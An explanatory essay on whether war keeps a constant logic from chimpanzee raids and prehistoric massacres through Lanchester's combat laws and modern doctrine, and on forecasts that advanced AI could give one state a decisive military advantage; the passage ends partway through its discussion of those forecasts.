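# Strategic continuity from prehistoric raiding to modern war, and forecasts of sudden military change from AI

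## What the dispute is about

Writers on strategy disagree about how much advanced artificial intelligence will change war. Some hold that fighting has followed the same logic from prehistoric raids to modern campaigns: gather more force than the enemy at one point, catch them unprepared, and act together. Others expect AI to shift military power so far and so fast that past wars will be a poor guide to future ones.

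The strong form of the forecast of sudden change is usually called "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses this term and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He argues that if AI progress speeds up sharply, a country a few months ahead could have far stronger systems than a rival whose systems are roughly human-level.

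A person can accept both the forecast of sudden military change from AI and the claim that strategy has an unchanging logic, or reject both. Whether the two conflict depends largely on what is supposed to stay the same.

### The nature and the character of war

Military writers usually begin by distinguishing the nature of war from its character. The nature of war is what all wars share, which is organised violence for political ends, under uncertainty, against an opponent who reacts. The character of war is how people fight in a given period, with the weapons, organisations and methods they have. On this account, a Roman siege and a drone strike in Ukraine have the same nature but differ greatly in character.

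The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) states that "the nature of war does not change; war is violent, competitive and chaotic." It adds that technology, economics, society and culture shape the character of warfare. General Mark Milley, then the most senior officer in the US armed forces, draws the same distinction in *Strategic Inflection Point* (2023) and traces it to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. The distinction lets Milley believe, without contradiction, that the nature of war is immutable and that its character is going through the most fundamental change in history.

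Some critics dispute the distinction between war's unchanging nature and its changing character. An essay published by the Association of the United States Army argues that the claim of an unchanging nature misreads Clausewitz. The passage at issue compares war with a chameleon, which changes colour and remains the same animal. But Clausewitz wrote that war is *more* than a true chameleon, which suggests that the changes go beyond appearance. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, has published doubts that the distinction dates back to Clausewitz. One participant in its discussion of the subject complained that strategic thinkers use the distinction to feel profound when they are not.

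The complaint has some force. If "nature" covers only what every war has by definition, no weapon could alter it, because a conflict without violence or political purpose would not count as war. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, describes two machine commanders who calculate how a battle between them would probably end, agree on the answer, and each destroy the share of their own forces they would have lost, without fighting. Someone could call that a war with a new nature or a new institution that has replaced war, and no observation would settle which description is right.

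Hoffman, a retired US Marine officer at the National Defense University, expects the essence of war to stay the same as machines become more intelligent. He means that war will still be politically directed violence full of friction, Clausewitz's word for the accidents, exhaustion and bad information that make simple things hard. Even if he is right, that would answer almost none of a defence planner's questions, such as which forces to buy and which rivals to fear.

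### Concentration, surprise and coordination

The continuity view also includes a more testable claim about how to win. Armies teach lists of "principles of war" (the British list has ten), and the argument relies mainly on three of them.

Concentration of force means being stronger than the enemy at a chosen place and time, whichever side is stronger overall. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) cites Napoleon's Italian campaign, in which the French beat two Austrian armies near Verona one at a time, before these could join up.

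Surprise means acting when, where or how the enemy does not expect. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy long-range bombers that Russia cannot replace. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, credits the success more to ingenuity and daring than to the drones, which roughly fits the argument for continuity. British doctrine treats surprise as a temporary advantage that a commander must exploit quickly.

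Coordination means making separate units and weapons work as one force. Milley's example is Blitzkrieg, the German way of war at the start of the Second World War, which combined armoured and other motor vehicles with aircraft and used radio to direct them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States had access to the same three technologies, but Germany was the first to combine them.

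These principles are advice, and armies revise the wording. In the 2022 edition of its principles, the UK Ministry of Defence replaced "concentration of force" with "concentration of effects" and "cooperation" with "integration", citing the spread of information and the pace of technological change. Under the new wording, units can stay far apart and still concentrate if their fire, jamming or cyber attacks reach the point that matters at the same time. A defender of continuity will see this as the old principle applied to new methods. A sceptic can answer that a principle rules out little if armies widen it whenever methods change.

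### Lanchester's two laws

Concentration has a standard mathematical form, which makes it easier to examine than the other two. Lanchester worked it out in 1914 by contrasting two kinds of fighting. When men fight with swords, one man ordinarily faces one man, so if a general sends twice as many to some part of the field, the extra men mostly wait behind the front rank. With firearms, many men can shoot at one, and the smaller force takes more fire per man than it can return.

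Let *A* and *B* be the numbers on the two sides, and let *a* and *b* be their effectiveness, meaning the rate at which one fighter puts enemies out of action. With aimed fire, each side loses people at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives the **square law**, as MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out:

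*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

The quantity on the left keeps its sign throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the larger term wins. A force's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the *square* of its numbers.

The **linear law** covers fighting in which extra numbers bring no such bonus. In hand-to-hand combat the length of the front limits how many duels can take place at once. Artillery firing blindly into an area gives a similar result for a different reason: the more troops stand in the area, the more of them each shell hits, so a side's losses rise with its own numbers as well as with the enemy's. In both cases the ratio of the two loss rates stays fixed as the numbers fall, and the result is:

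*aA* − *bB* = constant

Here strength is just effectiveness times numbers. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) gives the usual assignment: a linear law for ancient hand weapons, another linear law for modern indirect fire, and the square law for direct fire. Or, as Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, puts it in plainer terms, a force twice as large used to be twice as powerful, and machine guns and artillery made it four times as powerful. (The artillery half of that holds only when the gunners can aim at particular targets.)

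Suppose 100 fighters face 100 equally good enemies who have split into two groups of 50. The united side destroys one group and then attacks the other.

| Fighters left on the united side | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After beating the first 50 | about 87 | 50 |
| After meeting the second 50 | about 71 | 0 |

Under the square law, the united side has √(100² − 50²), or about 87, survivors after the first fight and √(7,500 − 2,500), or about 71, after the second. It loses 29 people, while the enemy loses everyone. Under the linear law, each side loses 50 people in the first fight, and the second is an even match that leaves nobody on either side. If the enemy had stayed together, neither side would have had an edge under either law, so the 71 survivors under the square law are due entirely to the enemy being divided.

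This is an idealised fight to the finish. Nobody retreats, takes cover, runs out of ammunition or receives reinforcements, and under the square law everyone can always find a target. MacKay reports that neither law fits the data well for battles such as Kursk, the 1943 tank battle. Researchers who let the exponents vary have found values that differ so much from battle to battle that he thinks models of this type are of little use for predicting a particular one. The equations are more useful for seeing when greater numbers are an advantage.

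To match an enemy with twice its numbers, a force needs soldiers who are each twice as effective under the linear law and four times as effective under the square law. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who could do the damage of sixteen riflemen and asked how many such gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000. Simple division gives 63, but the square law gives 250, because enemy fire that would have been spread over four riflemen falls on one gunner, who lasts a quarter as long. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that an army can make up for poor skill with a fairly small addition of soldiers under the square law but not under the linear law.

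A better-equipped side can escape this arithmetic if it can choose how the battle unfolds. MacKay gives the example of a force whose units are three times as effective as the enemy's but half as numerous. It loses if it fights the whole enemy at once, but if it can split the enemy in two and fight the halves in turn, it wins with nearly 60% of its units intact. Better technology and better generalship multiply each other's effects here. This matters for any claim about AI, which might plausibly supply some of both.

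Lanchester wrote that the importance of concentration had been "by no means a constant quantity", and that fire directed at an area instead of at individuals makes modern fighting more like ancient fighting. He allowed that numbers also mattered in the ancient world, through archery, the pressure of a crowd, and the pursuit of a broken army. On his account, the advice to concentrate may be very old, but how much it helps depends on the weapons. Guided missiles and drones arrive in bursts that a defender can partly intercept, so they fit neither of his laws well, and the naval analyst Wayne Hughes wrote separate "salvo equations" for them.

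### Four things "discontinuity" can mean

A discontinuity is a change much larger or faster than expected from the earlier trend. The term is of little use unless it is clear what has changed, and people arguing about AI and war could mean at least four different things.

One kind of discontinuity is a change in strategic principles. If dispersed forces regularly beat concentrated ones at the point of contact, or if sensors made surprise impossible, advice that had worked for millennia would stop working. The continuity view directly denies this kind of change.

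Strategists call a large change in the methods of war a revolution in military affairs, or RMA. In an RMA, new technology, methods and organisation together displace older ways of fighting. Wirtz quotes the defence analysts Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage, who define RMAs as "periods of discontinuous change that render obsolete or subordinate existing means of conducting war". The idea grew out of Soviet writing of the 1980s. Soviet theorists feared that American sensors linked to precision weapons would cancel the Soviet advantage in troop numbers. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted their thinking. CSET, a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University, stresses Marshall's view that technology only makes the revolution possible, and that it happens when armed forces devise new ways of operating and, often, new organisations to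 carry them out.

A believer in continuity can accept all of this. The strategist Colin Gray wrote in 1996 that the revolution in military affairs then under discussion might change the character of war but would not change its nature.

Relative power, meaning who could beat whom and by how much, is a separate matter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on safeguards built into computing hardware, describes how AI might upset it. An early lead in AI helps its owner build better AI and other technology, which widens the gap, and laggards may find it practically impossible to catch up while the growth continues. In the extreme case, the leader gains a decisive advantage, large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Every principle of war could survive such a shift in power. The stronger side might win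 precisely because its machines let it concentrate, surprise and coordinate better than anyone before it, which would be an example of strategic continuity.

The last candidate is a change in who makes the decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises the work of Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, as arguing that machines reason about war without the body and emotions that shape human judgement. This shift can be gradual. Officers still decide when they choose among plans that a machine has drafted, but they decide less when they approve targets faster than anyone could check them.

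Blitzkrieg shows that some of these can change without the others. Methods changed a great deal between the world wars. Relative power shifted sharply towards Germany, which overran much of Europe in about eighteen months by Milley's count, and then shifted back as American industry, the Soviet Union and the other Allies wore Germany down. The principles stayed the same, and human commanders made the decisions throughout. Davis argues that drones in Ukraine have transformed how armies fight, but both sides have them, and each has often adapted to the other's innovations in less than twelve weeks. His account describes a large change in methods but no lasting advantage for either army.

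### What counts as advanced AI

"Advanced AI" covers a wide range of systems in this debate, and people who have different ones in mind may not actually disagree. The range begins with systems that armed forces already use or are building. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes how AI helps analyse data and rank possible targets in the Maven Smart System, a military intelligence platform. The paper's main subject is software that drafts courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the US Department of War's 2026 strategy for spreading AI across its workforce and a plan to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified networks.

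Superintelligence is at the far end. Compagnoni uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Such a system might think much as people do but many times faster, or think better, or both. Systems between the two ends could do most of the work of a staff officer or a weapons engineer without surpassing the best people in everything.

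How a claim should be judged depends on where it falls on this range. Compagnoni accepted that the AI of early 2023 did not change the nature of war, and doubted only whether the same would be true of machines that were both superintelligent and conscious. Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on systems well beyond the human level, so the modest record of targeting software does not refute it, and the forecast does not show that targeting software will transform anything. The feedback loop, in which today's systems help build their successors, connects the two ends of the range. If that loop is strong, AI could go quickly from ranking targets in Maven to outthinking every general staff. If it is weak, armies will have years to adapt, and their rivals years to copy them.

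## The view that the logic of war has held since prehistoric raiding

The case for continuity begins with raiding, which is much older than armies. In a raid, a larger party surprises a smaller one, kills and goes home. Chimpanzees do this, and so did many of the small societies anthropologists have studied. On the continuity view, a general who masses troops against a weak point before the enemy can react is doing much the same thing on a bigger scale. If the pattern has persisted through every change in weapons since the spear, it will probably persist through AI as well.

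### Chimpanzee patrols

Chimpanzee communities hold territories, and parties of males sometimes walk quietly into a neighbouring community's territory. In *Fight the power*, Johnson and MacKay (2015) contrast these raids with "battles" between groups of similar size, in which the animals scream and charge but seldom injure each other. Raiders look for a lone member of the other community. One of them often pins the victim down while the rest bite and beat it, and many victims die.

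In a talk at Oxford on the evolution of strategy, Payne put the typical ratio in chimpanzee raids at about ten attackers to one victim, and said that a patrol without a heavy advantage retreats in silence and waits for a better chance. Experiments also suggest that chimpanzees respond to the balance of numbers. Researchers play the call of a strange male from a hidden loudspeaker and watch how the listeners respond. In one such experiment, only parties with at least three adult males approached the sound, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a 2022 review. Wilson, Britton and Franks, in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (2002), showed that a model derived from Lanchester's square law could predict when chimpanzees would be willing to join a contest. According to the review, this work suggests that they fight when they outnumber the other side by at least about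 1.5 to one. Real patrols usually have a much larger advantage.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham explains this behaviour with the "imbalance-of-power hypothesis". Chimpanzees split into small parties to forage, so a large party sometimes meets a neighbour with no help nearby. The attackers can kill that neighbour at very little risk to themselves. Wrangham and a colleague argued in 1991 that this low risk, more than any exceptional reward, allowed lethal raiding to evolve.

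Raiding can also bring rewards. The chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, killed many neighbouring chimpanzees and took over some of their land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that Ngogo females then had more young and that more of these survived.

The Ngogo community later split in two, and by 2018 there was a Western group of 83 and a Central group of 107. The smaller Western group did the killing. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) counts seven attacks on adult males and 17 on infants between 2018 and 2024. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports that another 14 Central males disappeared over the same period without having looked ill. Larson (2026), in *Why chimp friends turned into foes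 in an unprecedented 'civil war'*, describes how one of the victims died. A Western patrol of about 13 adults found a male called Basie near dusk, three of them surrounded him, and ten attacked him on the ground. Although the Western group was smaller overall, it outnumbered Basie ten to one in this attack, which is concentration of force in the strict sense.

Some critics have doubted that such killing is natural. Researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees bananas at Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall saw a community split and fight in the 1970s, but nobody fed those at Ngogo. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) compared study sites and found no relation between killing rates and measures of human disturbance. The science writer John Horgan thought the same paper undermined the idea that war has deep roots, because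 it showed killings between communities to be quite rare (Scientific American, *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*).

A rare event can still shape a species if it is deadly enough, so rarity is a weaker objection than the example of bonobos. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but they do not wage wars of this kind. Chimpanzee raids therefore cannot show by themselves what the common ancestor of all three species did.

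### The arithmetic of outnumbering

Lanchester's laws help to explain why an animal or a person would join a raid. Anyone who hangs back shares in the gains without risking death, so each member of the party has a reason to let the others fight. Johnson and MacKay argue that, under the square law, the risk to each attacker falls much faster than people would expect as the party grows.

Suppose the attackers outnumber equally skilled defenders by *k* to one and fight until every defender is dead. Under the linear law each side loses the same number, so an attacker's chance of dying is 1/*k*. Under the square law it is 1 − √(1 − 1/*k*²).

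| Attackers per defender | Attacker's risk of death, linear law | Attacker's risk of death, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |

At the odds Payne gives for chimpanzee patrols, an attacker would face a risk of about one in 200. Real raiders probably face even less risk, because they can retreat when a raid goes wrong.

Johnson and MacKay also propose that natural selection gave humans a "square law heuristic", an inherited sense that fighting strength rises faster than numbers do. Some of their evidence is indirect and comes from other primates. In species whose males fight one-on-one for mates, such as gorillas, males are much larger than females. Where males fight in coalitions, selection for big canine teeth is weaker, as expected if numbers matter more than individual strength. This evidence is consistent with the proposal but falls far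 short of proving it.

They also concede, awkwardly for the continuity view, that the square law, which fits real battles poorly, may suit early raiding better than the modern warfare for which Lanchester devised it. A lone victim has nobody to stand back to back with, while a company of a hundred can close ranks or fight in a narrow place where most of the enemy cannot reach it.

Two fights on the American plains illustrate this. Johnson and MacKay write that in 1866 the Sioux leader Crazy Horse and 2,000 warriors surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year he led 1,000 against a corral of wagons that held 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians. His final attack came up a ravine so narrow that the men in front blocked the fire of those behind, and after several hours the Sioux withdrew. Johnson and MacKay attribute the different outcomes to terrain. But the soldiers in the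 corral also had new breech-loading rifles and several thousand rounds, so the example could also support the view that weapons decide battles.

The advantage of numbers therefore seems to be greatest in the smallest fights, and large forces have ways to reduce it. A defender of continuity can reply that good commanders try to regain it. At Trafalgar, Nelson had fewer ships than his enemy. He drove two columns through the middle of the enemy line and had his ships attack part of it two to one while the rest lay downwind, out of the fight. Nelson worked by feel, but later British officers had an equation for the same idea, Lanchester's square law. In June 1916, Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the main British fleet, wrote to Lanchester that the law had become famous there.

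### Raids in small-scale societies

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley made the best-known case that people without states fought often and killed many. In *War Before Civilization* (1996) he argued that raids and ambushes killed more people in such societies than pitched battles did. Battles between villages or bands could involve lines of men shouting and shooting at each other, but they usually ended after a few casualties. Raids killed fewer people at a time but happened far more often, so the deaths added up.

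Later reviews broadly agree. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025), a cross-cultural comparison, follows Keeley in describing war in these societies as raids and ambushes on the places where people live, fought by volunteers, with little distinction between fighters and everyone else. Johnson and MacKay cite estimates that warfare caused around 15% of male deaths in the archaeological and ethnographic samples, and far more in some societies.

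They also retell an eyewitness account that contains all three principles that the continuity view rests on. In July 1771 the English explorer Samuel Hearne was travelling to the Arctic Ocean with a party of Dene when their scouts found an Inuit camp by the Coppermine River. The camp had only five tents, so the Dene worked out that they outnumbered the Inuit. They took a roundabout route along the lowest ground, through swamps and behind rocks, until they were within 200 yards. Then they lay and watched until about one in the morning, attacked together while the Inuit slept, and killed everyone in the camp without losing a man.

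Hearne thought his companions an undisciplined rabble, and he was surprised when they suddenly acted together, followed their leader without argument and gave one another whatever they lacked. This is one horrified witness's account of a single night. Still, the Dene counted the enemy, chose the hour and waited until everyone was ready, all without a written manual.

### Jebel Sahaba and Nataruk

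Eyewitness accounts go back only a few centuries. For anything older, archaeologists have to rely on bones.

The cemetery of Jebel Sahaba, in the Nile valley in northern Sudan, is at least 13,400 years old. Excavators in the 1960s found stone points among the skeletons, and for decades writers cited the site as the earliest known war. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, re-examined the bones under a microscope and found 106 injuries and other lesions that earlier researchers had missed. Of the 61 people they examined, 41 had at least one lesion, 25 had marks from arrows or spears, and 16 had wounds that had not begun to heal when they died. Men and women were affected about equally, and one victim was a child of about four with projectile wounds to the skull and thigh.

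About a quarter of the injured had both healed and unhealed wounds, so they had survived one attack and later suffered another. The mix of ages did not match a single massacre, and people had reopened some graves to add more bodies. Projectiles had struck from behind as often as from the front, which does not fit two lines of men facing each other. Crevecoeur and colleagues conclude that this community suffered repeated raids, skirmishes or ambushes, probably because a changing climate made groups along the Nile compete for land.

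People may have chosen the Jebel Sahaba cemetery for victims of violence, in which case the figures would exaggerate how dangerous life was. There, 62% of the dead had injuries, compared with 22% at the nearby cemetery of Wadi Halfa. Crevecoeur and colleagues consider this possibility and still think that the violence reflects relations between groups in the region. The bones also cannot show how many attackers there were. Wounds in the back suggest surprise, but the claim that the raiders outnumbered their victims is an inference from chimpanzees and later peoples.

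Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, looks more like a single attack. The University of Cambridge's *Evidence of a prehistoric massacre extends the history of warfare* describes the remains of 27 foragers who died at the edge of a lagoon between 9,500 and 10,500 years ago. Twelve skeletons were fairly complete, and ten of those had signs of a violent death, such as crushed skulls, broken hands and knees, and stone points lodged in two of the men. One woman was in late pregnancy, and the position of her body suggested that her hands and feet had been tied. Some of the points were obsidian, which is rare at nearby sites of the same period, so the attackers may have come from elsewhere.

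Christopher Stojanowski and other researchers at Arizona State University do not believe there was a massacre at Nataruk. The university's *ASU team digs into archaeological argument* (2016) summarises their reasons. Blows to a skull usually leave cracks that radiate from the point of impact, but the cracks at Nataruk run in grids or across the strongest parts of the bone, as they would if wet soil had slowly crushed the skulls. They also think people placed the bodies deliberately, and that the way they placed them changed over time, which would make Nataruk a cemetery.

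In *Reply to Stojanowski et al*, Mirazón Lahr, Rivera and colleagues answer that one of the disputed skulls has two separate points of impact with cracks spreading from them, and that they know of no soil pressure that could cause this. They add that the remains lay scattered over 20,000 square metres, with no burial pits.

The stone points are harder to explain away than the skulls. Even by Arizona State University's own account, at least one skeleton has a point embedded in the bone. One embedded point is evidence that somebody was shot, but it is not enough to show a massacre. Jebel Sahaba is the firmer case because it is older, people undoubtedly buried their dead there, and the argument does not depend on how a skull cracked.

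### How much war there was

The evidence is sparser before these sites. *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*, T. Greer's review of two of Payne's books in The Strategy Bridge, points out that archaeologists have plentiful evidence of war from the Mesolithic, the period after the last ice age, but much less from the Pleistocene before it, when humans evolved. One skeleton from Wadi Kubbaniya in Egypt, about 20,000 years old, has wounds inflicted by another person. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so even this skeleton falls within the last tenth of the species' history. *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene* (2015) notes that injuries are fairly common on older skulls, but most had healed, and a healed wound could as easily come from a fall or a quarrel as from a raid.

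Not every society has fought wars. Greer cites the anthropologist Douglas Fry's list of 70 societies without violent conflict between groups, and surveys in which 10 to 15% of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists first reached them. These figures are hard to interpret because researchers define war differently, and colonial governments may have forced some of the peaceful societies to stop fighting. In the same surveys, the other 85 to 90% of foraging societies had experienced war.

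The frequency of prehistoric war matters more for some claims than for others. Payne argues that the threat of war drove people to live in larger groups and to develop the larger brains they needed to get along in them. That argument depends on war having been common for a very long time, and the evidence for this is thin. Greer fairly criticizes Payne for mostly ignoring the problem. The claim of strategic continuity depends much less on how common war was, because it is about how people fight when they do fight. A society that never fights is therefore not a counterexample to it.

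### Whether raiding is strategy

Payne defines strategy as the purposeful use of violence for political ends, and writes that its essence for early humans was "to concentrate force in time and space against weaker enemies". By that standard the Dene at Coppermine were strategists. Chimpanzees are harder to classify because, as Payne granted in his Oxford talk, they may patrol and ambush out of an evolved inclination, without much thought about what the other side believes or wants. He regards the wars of extermination that ants fight as close to automatic.

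Payne illustrated the difference with a laboratory game. Two players who cannot see each other each choose one of two shapes. One wins if the shapes match and the other wins if they differ. Chimpanzees play close to the mathematical optimum and adjust quickly when the rewards change, but people do worse. Payne attributed this to people trying to read the opponent's mind, which is the wrong approach in so narrow a game, while chimpanzees just follow the rewards. If he is right, two players can face the same problem and reach similar moves by quite different kinds of thinking.

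The same could be true of raiding. Researchers have applied Lanchester's laws to ants, birds and lions as well as to people, although some species fit the linear law better. Wolves also attack when they outnumber their opponents, and other wolves killed 58 of the 155 wolves that researchers found dead in Yellowstone between 1998 and 2010. No one thinks wolves reason as Nelson did. The most likely explanation for the resemblance is that attacking with greater numbers works, and that the practice arose separately through evolution, experience and formal military study.

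This makes the continuity claim broader but less informative. If the constant is arithmetic, it applies to anything that fights under the right conditions, including machines, so AI would not overturn it. But the arithmetic does not determine who will have greater numbers or what one machine will be worth against one soldier. If the constant lies in human psychology, it explains much more about fear, honour and deception, but may not apply to a machine that plans a war. Writers on continuity often rely on both versions without distinguishing them.

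### Why technical leads fade

Extending the continuity view from raiding to a forecast about AI also requires the argument that new technology does not keep one side ahead for long. Colin Gray made this argument in 1996, when American strategists were excited about the sensors and guided weapons that had helped win the 1991 Gulf War. He accepted that these would matter and sometimes decide a war, but he doubted that the advantage would last. In 2025, Wirtz reviewed how well Gray's reasons had held up.

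Gray's first reason was that opponents adapt. He wrote that in war "what worked yesterday might not work tomorrow, precisely because it worked yesterday." He also found it odd to plan for a better version of the Gulf War when many observers expected insurgencies and other small wars. Five years later al-Qaeda attacked the United States, and American forces spent much of the next two decades hunting small groups of fighters. Precision weapons could kill individuals, but one of Wirtz's students wrote that they do little when the real target is an ideology.

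He also expected the technology to spread unusually fast because so much of it came from commercial firms. Both sides' use of cheap drones in Ukraine supports this prediction. Wirtz repeats an estimate by Milley and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt that ten $500 drones can immobilise a tank worth $10 million.

A third reason was that a force that depends on information is in trouble when the enemy cuts that information off. Some drone crews in Ukraine now steer through a long fibre-optic cable because the enemy jams their radio links. Gray also thought that new systems would mostly support older weapons, not replace them. He quoted the American naval strategist J. C. Wylie, who held that "the man on the scene with the gun" ultimately decided wars. Whether this will remain true is still unsettled. According to reports from the front, drones work better alongside artillery, and Wirtz can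 imagine a well-equipped combined force breaking through a drone defence before it has much effect. But he also wonders whether armed drones might one day take over the soldier's decisive role.

Wirtz judges Gray favourably overall, finding him prescient in many ways but mostly repeating well-known lessons from military history. The United States did build the network of sensors and precision weapons that enthusiasts had promised. The network then came to seem somewhat less promising as a way to win wars on its own, because costs rose, rivals acquired similar tools, and some enemies offered few targets worth hitting. Wirtz expects drones to follow the same course and attract less attention when some later weapon arrives.

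Neither of them includes a timescale. American forces routed Iraq's army in 1991 and again in 2003, using many of the same kinds of weapons. A twelve-year lead is brief by a historian's standards, but this one lasted long enough to defeat Iraq twice. Each of Gray's reasons also depends on a rival surviving the first encounter with enough time and money to copy or counter what beat it. That was true of the great powers he had in mind. Forecasters of decisive advantage disagree with him about whether it would be true of a country facing a much more capable AI.

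Gray also warned that change is nonlinear, so the world of 2006 might not be like 1996 "only more so", and that strategists should be wary of historical analogies. Both warnings apply to his own admirers if they infer from radio, tanks and guided bombs that an AI lead will fade.

### Force employment

The political scientist Stephen Biddle makes the most developed case that weapons matter less than they seem to. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that how an army uses its troops and weapons, which he calls force employment, explains the results of modern land battles better than numbers or technology do.

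Biddle starts with the firepower of the early twentieth century. Machine guns and quick-firing artillery could kill almost anyone who crossed open ground in view of the enemy. By 1918 armies had developed methods for surviving this, which Biddle calls the "modern system". Attackers spread out, use the terrain for cover, move in small groups that can act on their own, and suppress the defenders with supporting fire while they advance. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve to meet a breakthrough. These methods are difficult, and many armies never learn them.

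Biddle chose battles in which his theory and its rivals predict different results. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British in France with no great advantage in numbers, when most weapons favoured the defence. They used the new methods against a defence that had not fully adopted them, and broke through. If equipment decided battles, they should have failed, as attackers had for three years. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood in Normandy, the British attacked with a large superiority in tanks and aircraft. Their tanks advanced with too little infantry support against a deep German defence, and the attack stalled after the British had lost hundreds of tanks.

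Technology still matters in this theory. As weapons become more lethal, mistakes lead to heavier losses, so the gap widens between armies that use the modern system well and those that do not. Biddle argues that the 1991 war was so one-sided because advanced weapons let the coalition exploit Iraqi errors. On this theory, a new weapon should devastate an unskilled army but make much less difference against a skilled one.

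A few battles cannot show whether the theory is right, and it is easier to recognise good force employment once one knows who won. Biddle also limits the theory to conventional fighting on land, so it is of little help with nuclear weapons or attacks on a country's computer networks. AI raises a further difficulty because it could improve force employment itself. The theory treats weapons and skill as separate, since a state can buy tanks but needs years of training to learn how to use them. If software could coordinate dispersed units and supporting fire better than a good staff, a state might buy some of the skill as well. Biddle's finding that skill matters most would then be a reason to expect AI to have a larger effect on war.

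### The forecast about AI

Most people who hold the continuity view expect AI to change how wars are fought, and some, including Milley, expect large changes. But Milley and Schmidt call it an illusion to think that technology will change "the underlying human nature of conflict". Wirtz agrees that this nature will stay the same, though he assumes that weapons will become more autonomous.

The historian Barry Strauss (2025) states this view most firmly in *Modern Technology. Human Warfare*. He grants that AI may reduce the number of soldiers in combat, but holds that a new advance will always counter the last one and that "humans and human behavior will always dominate the battlefield." His examples are the Persian fleet that sailed into a Greek trap at Salamis in 480 BC and the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the Germans went around in 1940.

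In both cases, the side with the impressive technology lost. Strauss does not weigh them against cases in which that side won, such as the colonial wars in which European troops had machine guns and their opponents had none. The Germans of 1940 also relied on more than old-fashioned cunning, since Blitzkrieg was a new way of using technology.

In *The Case for Caution*, former US defence official Morgan Plummer (2025) makes a more guarded forecast. Plummer accepts that AI has revolutionary potential but argues that it was not yet revolutionary in practice. The gains in intelligence analysis, logistics and office work were useful but "evolutionary". Much of the argument rests on how easily the systems of the time failed, and better AI would weaken this part first. In one test, an autonomous weapon's sensors did not detect marines who walked up to it hidden in a cardboard box.

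The historical part of Plummer's argument should age more slowly. In the 1950s the US Army broke up its regiments and reorganised each division into five battle groups for a war with small nuclear weapons. The Army gave up this "Pentomic" design because the divisions were too small to fight for long and the weapons proved politically unusable. In the early 2000s it planned its forces around Future Combat Systems, a programme of networked and unmanned vehicles, and cancelled it after spending tens of billions of dollars. Plummer concludes that armed forces should use AI where it already works, experiment on a small scale, and put off any larger redesign until the people who would fight with these systems trust them.

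These failures are good evidence that armies misjudge what a technology will do for them, but weaker evidence that the technology will do little. Nuclear weapons transformed relations between the great powers in the same decade that the Pentomic division failed. Plummer's advice to wait is also riskier the faster AI changes war. The Pentomic reorganisation took nearly ten years, and an army that starts to reorganise only when AI has proved itself will be too late if a rival can open a lead faster than that.

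## The view that advanced AI could give one side a decisive advantage

The best-known forecast of such a lead is Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, inventing weapons day and night. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. A state one to three years ahead might beat its rivals as easily as the American-led coalition beat Iraq in 1991. If AI improves quickly enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

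Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have similar expectations in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but draw different conclusions. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which is superiority in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome nuclear weapons too. Eric Schmidt can make this forecast and still share Milley's view that the human nature of conflict will not change, because the forecast is about relative power.

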